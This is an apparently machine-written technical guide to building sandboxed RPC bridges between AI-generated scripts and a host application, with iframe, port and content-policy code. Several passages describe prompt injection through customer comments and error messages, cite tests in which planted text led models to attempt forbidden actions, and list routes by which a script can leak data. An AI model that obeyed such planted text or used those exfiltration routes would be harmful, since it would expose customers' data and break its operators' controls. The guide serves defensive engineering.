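# Capability-limited RPC bridges between sandboxed agent code and a host application

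## Why model-written scripts need a bridge to the host application

A capability-limited RPC bridge lets an untrusted program ask a trusted application for a few listed operations, and gives the program no other way to reach the application or anything beyond it. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a function call sent as a message to code running elsewhere, with the result returned in another message. Operating systems and browsers have used similar arrangements for decades, and they are now used for AI agents too. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. Many agents now do this by writing short programs, which often have to run inside a product that holds customer data and passwords.

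The *host* is the trusted application that holds the data, the credentials and the real functions. The *script* is an untrusted program that a model writes for one task. It runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no direct access to the host or the network. The *bridge* is the message-based mechanism the script uses to call the host. A *run* is one execution of one script.

### From single tool calls to scripts

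The older way for a model to operate software is the tool call, which Varda and Pai (2025), of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describe in *Code Mode*. The model emits a specially marked block of JSON, a text format for structured data, that names a function and its arguments. The program around the model stops it, runs the function, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another call. Varda and Pai object that when one call needs the previous call's result, the whole model has to process that result just to copy it out again. They propose showing the model the same functions as an ordinary programming interface and letting it write code that calls them. They also suspect that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls, because their training included millions of real software projects but only contrived examples of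 tool calls.

Take a web spreadsheet with a built-in assistant. It holds a table of 200 customers, with columns for id, name, email, region, revenue, rating (1 to 5) and comment. The host offers scripts five methods:

| Method | What the host does |
|---|---|
| `readRows` | returns rows from a sheet |
| `writeCells` | puts values into cells |
| `drawChart` | draws a chart from a description |
| `askModel` | sends a prompt to a language model and returns the answer; each call costs the host money |
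| `sendReport` | emails a sheet to a recipient, so data leaves the application |

A user asks what the unhappy customers are complaining about and where they are, and wants the answer sent to the sales team. The assistant writes this:

```js
const rows = await host.readRows({ sheet: "Customers", first: 1, last: 200 });
const unhappy = rows.filter(r => r.rating <= 2);
const comments = unhappy.map(r => r.comment).join("\n");
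const themes = await host.askModel({ prompt: "Name the main complaints:\n" + comments });
const counts = {};
for (const r of unhappy) counts[r.region] = (counts[r.region] ?? 0) + 1;
const bars = Object.entries(counts).map(([region, count]) => ({ region, count }));
await host.writeCells({ sheet: "Summary", start: "A1", values: [[themes]] });
await host.drawChart({ type: "bar", data: bars, x: "region", y: "count" });
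await host.sendReport({ sheet: "Summary", to: "sales-team" });
```

To write the script, the model needs the column names but none of the rows. Models read and write text as word fragments called tokens, and providers bill by the token. Suppose each row is 60 tokens, 40 of them in the comment, so the 200-row table is 200 × 60 = 12,000 tokens. An assistant restricted to single tool calls would call `readRows`, summarise the comments itself, call `writeCells`, `drawChart` and `sendReport`, and then answer the user. That takes five passes through the model, and the table is in the input of the last four, which adds up to 4 × 12,000 = 48,000 tokens before any discount for repeated input. With the script, the table stays in the sandbox. If 30 customers are unhappy, the script sends only their comments to `askModel`, in a single call with 30 × 40 = 1,200 tokens of comments.

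### How much scripts save in practice

In the best-known measurement, Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) reports that replacing an MCP server's tools with a code interface cuts token use by 81%. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of describing an application's tools to a model.) The figure appears to come from one demonstration, described in WorkOS's *Cloudflare* (2025), in which a Cloudflare executive had two agents create 31 calendar events. One agent made more than 30 calls, while the other wrote a loop and used 81% fewer tokens. When the request was for a single event, the code interface used 32% fewer.

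Pydantic, which makes Monty, a small Python interpreter for agent code, reported smaller savings. Its agent had to compare the weather in London and Paris using three functions. Having the agent write a script cut the number of passes through the model from four to two, the time from 12.2 to 9.1 seconds, and the input from 4,100 to 3,300 tokens. The cost fell only slightly, from $0.019 to $0.017. Pydantic calls the savings relatively modest and says this is because the task was simple.

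Calling tools from a script can sometimes cost more than calling them directly. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* reports that scripts cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, but raised cost by about 8% on a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls. Accuracy did not change on either benchmark. If the model has to reason about each result before it can choose the next call, a script cannot skip the pass through the model, so writing and starting the script only adds overhead.

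All three companies make the systems they measured, so outside tests deserve more weight. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), Rai, an independent researcher who registered the analysis plan in advance, ran three openly available models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Scripts cut tokens per task by 84% for Qwen3.8-27B, 70% for Gemma-4-26B and 90% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Success rose from 86% to 99% for Qwen and from 36% to 56% for Nemotron, while Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be chance. The tasks come from only 21 templates, but a stricter analysis that accounted for this still found an advantage for Qwen and Nemotron on a score combining success, tokens and time. Without hand-written descriptions of what each function returns, however, Gemma's success with scripts fell by 22.7 points and Nemotron's by 39.5, leaving both well below their success rates with plain tool calls.

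Results vary across other models as well. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 benchmark tasks, and code matched or beat JSON calls for 11 of the models. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the escape code for a line break where the script needed a real one. On chains of twelve or more calls, code led by 18.8 points. However, the benchmark's functions only echoed their arguments, so it tests whether a model writes the right calls but not what a script does with real results.

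Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used ten real servers in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*. Scripts used fewer tokens and turns and took less time on average than calling tools one at a time, with similar quality on most tasks. Scripts did worse on some tasks that spanned three servers, typically because the script didn't handle a case that an agent making one call at a time could have recovered from. There is therefore a good case for scripts in work like the spreadsheet task, which has many rows and several calls in a known order. Felendler and colleagues also warn that running code greatly widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can interfere.

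### What the script inherits from eval

The quickest way to run a script is one line, `eval(script)`. JavaScript's `eval` runs a piece of text as part of the program that called it, with no boundary between them. In the spreadsheet, the script could call every function the page can call, read whatever the page keeps in browser storage, and send requests that the spreadsheet's server would accept as the logged-in user's. On a server the risk is worse, because the script could reach files, environment variables, database connections, and API keys (the secret strings that identify a paying customer to another service). `eval` would give the ten lines above all of this access, though they need none of it.

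*Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?* (Agrawal, 2026), a talk by a developer educator at Cloudflare, sorts the resulting dangers into three kinds. The most mundane is broken code, which can do harm without an attacker. A model might import a package that does not exist or write a loop that never ends. If the code runs inside the spreadsheet's own page, an endless loop over 200 rows freezes the page, and the user may lose unsaved work.

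Over-helpful code is harder to notice. In Agrawal's example, code generated to configure a database connection searches the environment for available settings and reads every secret stored there. In the spreadsheet, a user might ask for revenue to be converted to euros. No method supplies exchange rates, so the script searches the application's configuration, finds a key for a currency service and uses it. The user gets the right answer, but the key has passed through code that no one reviewed, and it may turn up in a log or an error message.

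The third danger is prompt injection, text that a model treats as instructions although it came from someone with no right to give any. An attacker can type the instructions to the model directly or, in the indirect form as Felendler and colleagues define it, plant them in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads later during ordinary work. Customers write the comment column of the customer table, so an attacker could plant instructions there. If the assistant has read the comments to answer one question, a hostile comment can influence the script it writes for the next. Keeping rows out of the model's input, as the example script does, reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it, because `askModel` still reads the comments, and when a script fails, the model usually reads the error message before it tries again. Felendler and colleagues showed that text planted in an error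 message could influence the rewritten script.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) cites a test of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. The test environment blocked any real effect, and some models in both groups attempted it far more often than their group's average. Even the lower rate is much too high for code that runs with the application's full access.

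A better model would shrink all three dangers. Only a change in what the script can reach puts a ceiling on the damage.

### Least authority and the confused deputy

The principle behind that ceiling is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, says that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It also says that a program should have no access until someone grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default because a missing entry on a list of permissions blocks a legitimate request, which a user soon reports, while a missing entry on a list of prohibitions leaves a hole that normal use never reveals. Agrawal compares the two approaches to giving a visitor either the keys to three rooms or a master key and a list of ten thousand forbidden rooms.

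Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* refines the principle by dividing "privilege" into permissions and authority. A program's *permissions* cover what it can do directly, while its *authority* covers every effect it can cause, including by asking other programs. The card game Solitaire, for example, needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saved games, but on an ordinary operating system it can do everything its user can, including send email. Under least authority, it would get only what it needs. The spreadsheet script has no permission to use the network, but the bridge's `sendReport` call gives it the authority to move data out of the application, which a check of the sandbox alone would miss.

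Indirect authority is also the source of the *confused deputy*, a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s. Any customer could run Tymshare's compiler, which kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler let customers name a file for debugging output, and one customer typed the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

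Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but a customer might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and its own licence but could not specify which it was using when it opened a file, and the file name did not show whether whoever supplied it had permission to write there.

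Hardy's solution is the *capability*, an idea that Miller and Shapiro trace to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A capability is a reference that both names something and carries the permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes it as "an unforgeable ticket". The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one. Miller and Shapiro point out that Unix users encounter both designs daily. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names, so `cp` needs permission to open any file its user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no access to other files. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call the pairing of names with permissions "no designation without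 authority", and they argue that systems built on access control lists cannot have this property because they keep the two separate.

In the spreadsheet, `host.readRows` is a capability in this sense. A script that holds it can request rows. Without it, the script can't reach the data by guessing a string or by any other route. The arguments `"Customers"` and `"sales-team"`, however, are plain names, like those Tymshare's customers typed.

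### One call, from script to host and back

Each function on the sandbox's `host` object is a stub, a stand-in that turns a call into a message and contains none of the spreadsheet's code. When line 1 of the script calls `host.readRows`, the stub gives the call a number, posts the first message below to the host, and leaves the script waiting at `await`.

```js
// from the script to the host
{ id: 1, method: "readRows", args: { sheet: "Customers", first: 1, last: 200 } }

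// from the host to the script
{ id: 1, result: [ { id: 1, region: "North", rating: 2, comment: "..." /* and so on */ } /* 199 more rows */ ] }
```

On the host side, the message goes to the *dispatcher*, the code that checks each call and runs the matching method. The dispatcher looks up `readRows` in the *whitelist*, the complete list of methods a script may call, and refuses any method that isn't there. It then checks that `sheet` is a string and that `first` and `last` are whole numbers within the limits. If both checks pass, it runs the real function, which queries the database over the host's own connection. The host posts the rows back under the same number as the original message, the stub matches that number to the waiting call, and the script moves on to line 2. If the dispatcher had refused the call, the reply would have contained an error instead of a result.

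The database password never enters the sandbox. Varda and Pai count this among the main advantages of their design. The trusted side holds the access tokens and adds them to each outgoing request, so the model cannot write code that leaks them. Anthropic's documentation describes the same round trip in its own product, where a function call inside the container pauses the code until the developer's application supplies the result.

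The example makes five such trips, one for each method. Everything else in the ten lines (filtering, joining and counting) happens inside the sandbox and needs no permission.

### What the bridge leaves undecided

A bridge limits which operations a script can perform, but it doesn't ensure that permitted operations are used wisely. A script allowed to call `writeCells` on the customer table can fill the revenue column with blanks using only listed methods and well-formed arguments. Bad data can also pass through the bridge. In one experiment, Felendler and colleagues had a tool return the wrong person's pass key. The agent's program put the key into a correct database query, the query ran without error, and the user received a list of doors that somebody else could open.

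The arguments also reintroduce Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the host as the deputy. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three widely used toolkits (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all of them control which tools an agent can see, but none checks by default whether a particular call is allowed with the values it passes. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard path executed a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. The tool was on the list, the account number had the right format, and there were no other checks. The spreadsheet would have the same vulnerability if `sendReport` accepted any email address.

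A call can also name data the user has no right to see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the access rules allow the agent but not the user to access a target, and the agent accesses it on the user's behalf. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has administrative access to the personnel database. In the spreadsheet, the host process can read every sheet. A call to `readRows` with `sheet: "Salaries"` passes the whitelist and the type check, so the method itself has to check the request against the user's rights, not the host's.

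Methods that are harmless individually can also do harm in combination. `readRows` sends nothing out of the application, and `writeCells` only changes a sheet that the user can see. But a script that can also call `sendReport` can copy all 200 email addresses onto the summary sheet and mail it in three permitted calls.

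## Isolating the script and opening a private message channel

A whitelist only controls calls that go through the bridge. If a script can also send its own web requests or read data the spreadsheet's site stores in the browser, it can bypass the dispatcher's restrictions. The sandbox therefore has to block all outside access except through a single message channel to the host.

### Where a script can run

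Five kinds of sandbox suit short scripts. The table describes each one before the host adds any methods or restrictions.

| Sandbox | Time to start | What a script can reach by default | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed iframe (a web page embedded in the host's page) | depends on browser and device | its own empty page, and the network | every browser has it, and browser makers maintain it |
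| Web Worker (a background thread in the browser) | depends on browser and device | the network and much of the site's storage, as the logged-in user | the host can kill it in the middle of a loop |
| QuickJS compiled to WebAssembly | under 0.3 ms for the native engine; the browser also loads a 500 KB module once | only the JavaScript language | it shares no objects with the host |
| V8 isolate (a separate instance of Chrome's JavaScript engine, here on a server) | a few milliseconds | on Cloudflare, the same network as the program that started it | fast JavaScript, cheap enough to throw away after each run |
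| Monty (Pydantic's Python interpreter) | 0.8 ms from an open pool, 5 ms with a new pool | the clock and a source of randomness | it contains no file, network or process functions |

The timings come from the makers and are only roughly comparable. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* gives the Monty figures, measured in September 2026, along with 195 ms for a Docker container, 1,500 ms for a hosted sandbox service and 2,700 ms for Pyodide, standard Python compiled for the browser. Most of these differences hardly matter for a single run. Pydantic's weather task took 9.1 seconds with a script, so a 195 ms container would have added about 2%.

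Fast start-up matters more because it makes a new sandbox for every run practical. Varda and colleagues point out that when containers are slow to start, operators are tempted to reuse one for several tasks, which weakens security. According to Cloudflare's *Sandbox security*, all code loaded into one of its isolated Workers shares that Worker's memory. If the spreadsheet reused a sandbox, customer emails that one run had read could still be there for the next. Monty also reuses worker processes, by default replacing each one only after 1,000 sessions. Pydantic's *Security Model* advises lowering that number to 1 when callers do not trust each other.

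A Web Worker on its own is a poor sandbox, even though it runs in a separate thread. It can't touch the visible page, but it has the same origin as the page that started it, so a script inside it could send requests to the spreadsheet's server as the logged-in user. It is still useful inside another sandbox because the host can stop it at any moment.

By contrast, QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine by Fabrice Bellard, has no browser functions when compiled to WebAssembly unless someone supplies them. WebAssembly is a binary format that browsers run in a closed block of memory. The native version of QuickJS completes its whole life cycle in under 300 microseconds. The package quickjs-emscripten provides the browser build, with limits on memory and running time, and exposes no host functions by default. It can create many runtimes, each with its own JavaScript heap, inside one loaded module.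 Because QuickJS is written in C, a memory bug in it might let one runtime reach another in the same module, though not the host's memory. Scripts run more slowly in QuickJS than in a browser's engine because QuickJS interprets code that the browser's engine would compile.

An isolate keeps that speed, and Varda and colleagues put its memory use at a few megabytes, compared with hundreds for a container. They acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox around its isolates and installs V8 security fixes within hours. A team that embeds V8 in its own server takes on the same work. Teams that rent isolates pay for each new one. At Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* price of $0.002 each, 10,000 spreadsheet runs a day would cost about $20.

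Monty leaves out the most. Pydantic argues that a container starts with everything and the operator then removes the dangerous parts, whereas Monty starts with nothing. Its interpreter has no instruction that opens a file or a network connection, so the operator has none to block. The interpreter can still have bugs. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a public contest with a $5,000 prize for breaking out and obtaining a secret. A participant succeeded in less than 48 hours, and Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16. The contest drew almost 1.5 million requests and produced no second escape, although another participant found a weakness in its virtual file system. Willison (2026), a developer who had an AI agent try a release later that month, found that the time and memory limits worked as advertised and that unsupported features generally failed with clean errors. This test is more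 reassuring about ordinary scripts than about hostile ones. An escaped script would run in a worker process on the application's machine, with the application's operating-system privileges, so a server that holds customer data should put another barrier around that process.

Monty also runs only part of Python, while the spreadsheet's assistant writes JavaScript. The spreadsheet's functions are in a web page, so an iframe is the natural choice, with a worker or QuickJS inside it if the extra protection is worth the trouble.

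### Why Figma changed engines in 2019

Figma, a design tool that runs in the browser, faced the same choice for plugins written by outside developers. It first spent about a month on an iframe version. Figma's *How to build a plugin system on the web* gives two reasons for dropping it. Plugin authors, many of them designers, had trouble with `await`, which every call through a message channel needs. Copying a large document into the frame was also slow, taking 14 seconds for one of Microsoft's files. Neither problem matters much in the spreadsheet, where a model writes the `await`s and the table has 200 rows. Figma estimated that a message round trip takes about 0.1 ms, so messaging for the example script's five calls takes roughly half a millisecond.

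After testing a JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly, Figma chose the Realms shim, a library from Agoric. The shim ran plugins in the browser's own engine, on the same thread as Figma, and hid the browser's functions from them. Plugins ran at full speed, and developers could use their normal debugging tools.

On Saturday 14 September 2019, a vulnerability in the shim appeared in a public GitHub issue, and several more were reported privately on Monday. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) traces them to one class of mistake, in which the shim confused objects from inside the sandbox with objects from outside. Both sides used the same engine, so their objects looked alike, and the separation depended on the shim tracking which side each object came from.

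Figma stopped approving new plugins on the Saturday, started work on a replacement on the Monday, and shipped it nine days later, on 25 September. The replacement was QuickJS compiled to WebAssembly. QuickJS represents objects so differently from the browser's engine that code cannot mistake one engine's objects for the other's. An audit of the published plugins found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Agoric had fixed all of them by then, but Figma stayed with QuickJS, although it ran some plugins more slowly, because it considered the design inherently more secure.

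Figma was able to replace the engine under a live product in only nine days because it had already tried the alternative and had built its plugin system so that one sandbox could replace another. It takes little work to keep the same option open in a bridge. Cloudflare's *Codemode*, a library for running agent scripts, works with any sandbox that provides a single `execute` method, which takes the code and a set of functions and returns a result.

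### Setting up the iframe and its port

A browser's `MessageChannel` object creates two linked ports, and a message posted to one port arrives only at the other. The code below gives each run a new frame and a new channel. The first part is the page inside the frame, and the rest runs in the host.

```js
const framePage = `<meta http-equiv="Content-Security-Policy"
  content="default-src 'none'; script-src 'unsafe-inline' 'unsafe-eval'">
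<script>
  addEventListener("message", function start(event) {
    if (event.source !== parent) return;
    removeEventListener("message", start);
    const port = event.ports[0], waiting = new Map(), host = {};
    let lastId = 0;
    port.onmessage = ({ data }) => waiting.get(data.id)(data);
    for (const method of event.data.methods)
      host[method] = args => new Promise((resolve, reject) => {
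        waiting.set(++lastId, r => "error" in r ? reject(new Error(r.error)) : resolve(r.result));
        port.postMessage({ id: lastId, method, args });
      });
    (async () => {}).constructor("host", event.data.script)(host);
  });
</script>`;

function startRun(script, methods, dispatch) {
  const { port1, port2 } = new MessageChannel();
  port1.onmessage = event => dispatch(port1, event.data);
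  const frame = document.createElement("iframe");
  Object.assign(frame, { sandbox: "allow-scripts", hidden: true, srcdoc: framePage });
  frame.addEventListener("load", () =>
    frame.contentWindow.postMessage({ script, methods }, "*", [port2]), { once: true });
  document.body.append(frame);
}

addEventListener("message", event => {
  if (event.origin === "null") event.stopImmediatePropagation();
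}, true);
```

**The sandbox attribute.** An iframe with an empty `sandbox` attribute can't run scripts, and `allow-scripts` restores only that ability. Leaving out `allow-same-origin` matters just as much. Browsers separate sites by origin, roughly the site's address, and without that permission the frame gets a unique origin, so its script can't access the spreadsheet's page, cookies or storage. If the host added `allow-same-origin`, the browser would treat the frame's page as part of the spreadsheet, and the script could access it directly.

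This mistake is easy to copy. Willison's *25 posts tagged "iframes"* reproduces the frame from Cerebras Coder, a 2024 demonstration that ran model-written apps. Its nine permissions included both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`, and one that lets the frame send the whole browser tab to another address. That may put little at risk in a demonstration with no customer data, but in the spreadsheet the same permissions would cancel the sandbox.

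**The content policy.** A separate origin prevents the script from reading most replies from other sites, but the browser may still send the requests, which can carry data out. A Content Security Policy, a list of what a page may load and connect to, prevents most of this. The code uses the default policy from Cloudflare's *Browser integration*, which documents a ready-made sandbox called `IframeSandboxExecutor`. `default-src 'none'` forbids everything by default, and the next part uses `'unsafe-inline'` and `'unsafe-eval'` to allow inline and evaluated code, because the frame exists to run untrusted code.

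The policy has to come before anything else in the frame's page. Willison found that a policy placed there in a `meta` tag holds even if later code tries to change it. However, a frame built with `srcdoc` also inherits the host page's policy. If that policy bans inline scripts, as a strict one does, the frame's code won't run, and the host has to serve the frame's page from a separate address with its own policy.

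For each run, the host creates a `MessageChannel`, keeps `port1`, and transfers `port2` into the frame along with the script. Transferring the port leaves the host without a working copy of it. The `"*"` allows the message to go to any origin, which is normally bad practice, but a frame with its own opaque origin has no address to use instead. It is safe here because the host sends the message when the frame first loads, before any untrusted code has run. `{ once: true }` removes the load listener after that first load, so the host doesn't try to send again if the script later moves its frame to another page.

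The frame checks that the starting message comes from its parent, then stops listening. Without that check, another frame on the page could send a starting message first and supply a port of its own. The stubs are the same ones that the example script has been calling all along. (A full version would also tell the host when the script ends or fails.)

The host takes bridge calls only from `port1`, but the script can still call `parent.postMessage` to send a message to the host's window. Any message handler on the page would receive it, including one in an unrelated chat widget or analytics library. The last three lines of code therefore discard every window message whose origin is `"null"`, the origin browsers report for a sandboxed frame. These lines have to run before the page's other scripts. If the page embeds another sandboxed widget that relies on window messages, the host needs a specific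 exception for it.

### What a port proves about the sender

Many designs use `window.postMessage` for everything instead of opening a private channel. All messages to the window then arrive at the same handlers, whichever frame or pop-up sent them, so each handler has to identify the sender. Researchers have measured how often websites fail to do this correctly.

Son and Shmatikov examined the 10,000 most popular sites in 2013 and found that many checked the sender's origin incorrectly or not at all, which left 84 of them open to attack. *A First Look at Firefox OS Security* (2014) found that 56 of the 83 phone apps that registered a message handler failed to check the origin. It counted an app as failing only if its handler never read the origin, so it would have missed incorrect checks. In *PMForce*, Steffens and Stock (2020) searched 100,000 sites with a tool that works out which messages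 would trigger dangerous code. They found potentially exploitable data flows in 252 distinct handlers, and the tool built working attacks for 111. These counts use different denominators, so they don't show whether the mistake is becoming less common, but it still occurs. *Exploiting PostMessage Handlers to Achieve DOM XSS* (Kounelis, 2026) describes recent cases that the security company Synack found in its clients' sites.

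Even a correct origin check is weak for sandboxed frames because they all have the origin `"null"`, so the check can't distinguish the current run's frame from any other sandboxed frame. Comparing `event.source` with the frame's window is better because it identifies the frame. However, the frame can load a different page and keep the same window, so messages from the new page would also pass this check.

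A port is a capability because only code that holds `port2` can send to `port1`, and code can't guess or copy a port. If the frame navigates to another page, the new page doesn't get the old page's port. If the host creates one channel per run, it can attach that run's methods, budget and log to the port from the start, and never has to rely on a message to identify the run.

A message that arrives on the port may not have been written by the stub. The script runs in the same page as the stub and can change the functions the stub depends on, so it can post arbitrary messages, including ones with invented method names or repeated call numbers. The dispatcher has to treat every message on the port as if the script wrote it.

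Cloudflare's `IframeSandboxExecutor` works without a port. It creates a hidden iframe for each run and accepts only messages that come from the current iframe and carry the run's nonce, a random value used once. When the run ends or times out, it removes the iframe and the listener. The nonce keeps late messages from an earlier run out of the current one and prevents a sender that has never seen it from forging a message. But any script on the host page, including third-party ones, can listen for window messages and read the nonce. Messages sent through a port reach only the holder of the other end, so a design with ports has little need for a nonce, except perhaps in the first message, which hands over the port.

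DartPad, Google's online editor for the Dart programming language, uses a port, but its iframe creates the channel. In the sandbox code published by Dart (2026), the iframe then loads its own libraries before posting one port to its parent, so the port's arrival signals that the frame is ready. However, the host must listen for a window message and decide whether to trust the port in it. This is less risky for DartPad than for the spreadsheet because DartPad's host mostly sends requests to load a module or run a program, and the sandbox returns results and console output. In the spreadsheet, whoever supplied the port could call `sendReport`, so the host should create the channel.

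Meiser, Laperdrix and Stock (2021) point out in *Careful Who You Trust* that a website that checks message origins properly is still exposed to the weaknesses of the partner sites it accepts, because an attacker who exploits a vulnerability in a partner can send messages with the right origin. A sandboxed script is untrusted from the start, so knowing which run sent a call doesn't make the call safe.

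### Closing the network

Suppose a hostile script has read the customer table and is trying to send out the 200 email addresses without calling `sendReport`. At 25 characters each, they total 5,000 characters, which fits in a single URL. The script can leak them through any browser feature that requests a URL it supplies, and `fetch` is only one of these.

In a Content Security Policy, `connect-src` controls connections such as `fetch` and WebSockets. Images and forms have their own directives, `img-src` and `form-action`. Cloudflare warns that relaxing any of the three can let the script communicate with outside systems and expose what the host's tools returned. Starting from `default-src 'none'` blocks images, fonts, stylesheets and connections. It doesn't apply to forms, but the `sandbox` attribute blocks them unless the host adds `allow-forms`.

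Other ways to send data out need separate treatment. The script can send its own frame to a new address that contains the data. The frame's policy doesn't prevent this, but the host page's policy can, through `frame-src`, which lists the addresses that the page's frames may load. WebRTC, the browser's system for calls between users, opens connections that `connect-src` doesn't govern. A script can also write data into a domain name and hint that the page will need that domain, which can cause the browser to look up the name in advance. Browsers differ on these details and change them, so each supported browser needs its own check.

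Running the script in a Web Worker inside the frame closes most of these exits. A worker has no page, so it has no images, forms or links and can't navigate, and it can't open a WebRTC connection. The policy that the worker inherits from the frame covers what remains, mainly `fetch`, WebSockets and imported scripts. The frame's page has to start the worker from text, which requires `worker-src blob:` in the policy, and pass the port to it. Using a worker also lets the page end a script stuck in an endless loop. Cloudflare warns that its timeout can't interrupt such a loop in an iframe, because the loop also blocks the timer. Running the script in QuickJS inside the frame closes the same exits, since QuickJS has none of those browser features.

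Teams often loosen a policy later, for good reasons. In an experiment Willison built, when a request is blocked, the host prompts the user to decide whether to add that site to the allowed list. This works well for a small app that needs public data, but if the sandbox holds a customer table, one click on "OK" would let the script send the whole table to the approved site.

On a server, a single setting usually controls a script's network access. Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers, which are isolates that run code supplied at runtime, have an option called `globalOutbound`. If the host sets it to `null`, `fetch()` and `connect()` throw errors and the script has no network access. If the host omits it, the script inherits the network access of the program that started it, which usually means the whole public internet. Cloudflare's Codemode library, which is built on Dynamic Workers, sets the option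 to `null` by default, so omitting it there blocks network access instead.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of default, since every non-malicious script still works without the `null`. An explicit `globalOutbound: null` takes one line and is worth adding even where the library already sets it.

The option also accepts a third value, a host service that receives every request the script makes. The host can then block requests, rewrite them or add credentials. Varda and colleagues built this feature but recommend it mainly for compatibility with existing web interfaces, because filtering a request requires understanding its full meaning. They find it easier to write a small set of functions that do only what the host wants to allow. The spreadsheet takes this approach. Its isolate or frame has no network access, and `sendReport` is the only method meant to carry data out, under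 limits that the host sets. Pydantic similarly warns that in Monty, a host function that fetches any web address gives the script open network access again.

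## Choosing the methods a script may call

Once the network is closed, the whitelist is the only limit on what a script can do outside its sandbox. Every method on it gives the script some of the host's power, so each one needs a definite purpose and a narrow scope.

### From tasks to methods

A good whitelist starts from users' tasks. For each task, the team building the bridge lists what the script can't do inside the sandbox and writes one method for each item. The list for the complaint report has five items, and each also has a tempting general method that would cover it.

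| The task needs to | Narrow method | General method to refuse | What the general method would also allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| read customer rows | `readRows` | `runQuery(sql)` | reading or deleting any table |
| put results in a sheet | `writeCells` | `runMacro(code)` | running code inside the host |
| show a chart | `drawChart` | `renderHtml(html)` | putting a program into the user's page |
| summarise comments | `askModel` | `callService(name, body)` | using every service the host has a key for |
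| share the result | `sendReport` | `fetch(url)` | sending any data to any address |

A general method can cover many future tasks, but its calls are harder for the host to check. To decide whether to allow a `readRows` call, the host only has to look at a sheet name and two numbers. For `runQuery`, it has to work out from the SQL which tables the query accesses and what it does to them.

The host can add methods as new needs arise. For the user who wanted revenue in euros, it can add a sixth method, `getExchangeRate({ from, to })`, which calls the currency service with the host's own key and returns one number. Developers can use the host's log of refused calls to help decide which methods to add, since models tend to call plausible methods that don't exist.

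Some methods should be left off the list. CopilotKit's *Open Generative UI*, the documentation for a library that lets agents build small interfaces in a sandboxed iframe, advises developers to keep the set of host functions "small and obvious". One of the two functions in its demonstration, `evaluateExpression`, takes an arithmetic expression from the frame, checks that it contains only digits, operators, brackets, dots and spaces, and runs it on the host page with JavaScript's `Function` constructor. The frame could have done this arithmetic itself. If a developer later allowed letters so that users could write `sqrt`, the frame could run arbitrary code on the host page.

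### Typed functions or filtered HTTP requests

A team whose application already has a web interface might prefer to let scripts send HTTP requests to it through a filter. Varda and colleagues advise against this unless compatibility requires it, because the filter would have to account for everything each request could do. Suppose the spreadsheet's filter allows requests to `/sheets/Customers`. It must also handle any header that the server accepts for turning a read into a deletion, and any other address that accepts requests in batches. If the server later gains a new parameter, the filter will let it through until someone notices.

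A typed wrapper avoids the problem because the host writes the outgoing request itself. The script supplies a sheet name and two row numbers, and the host builds a request around them, so there is no place for an unexpected header. The same declarations tell the model what it can call:

```ts
interface Host {
  readRows(a: { sheet: string; first: number; last: number }): Promise<Row[]>;
  writeCells(a: { sheet: string; start: string; values: Cell[][] }): Promise<void>;
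  drawChart(a: ChartSpec): Promise<void>;
  askModel(a: { prompt: string }): Promise<string>;
  sendReport(a: { sheet: string; to: string }): Promise<void>;
}
```

TypeScript declarations also use few tokens. In Varda and colleagues' example, a chat room with three operations takes about 15 lines of TypeScript, compared with more than 70 in OpenAPI, the usual format for describing web interfaces. However, the declarations only inform the model. According to CopilotKit, its framework doesn't validate arguments against the parameters a developer declares, so the host has to check them itself.

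Someone has to write and review each wrapper and update it when the service behind it changes, and a script can't use a feature nobody has wrapped. Varda and colleagues concede that plain HTTP may be better when the model already knows a popular interface from its training, or when the script needs a library built on that interface. Cloudflare chose plain HTTP for its own MCP server, which covers the whole Cloudflare API with two tools, described in under 1,000 tokens, and leaves the model to write the requests. Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference* documents the general version, in which a script passes a method, path and body to a `request` function and the host adds the credentials. The script can still use whatever the key permits, so the key's permissions serve as the whitelist.

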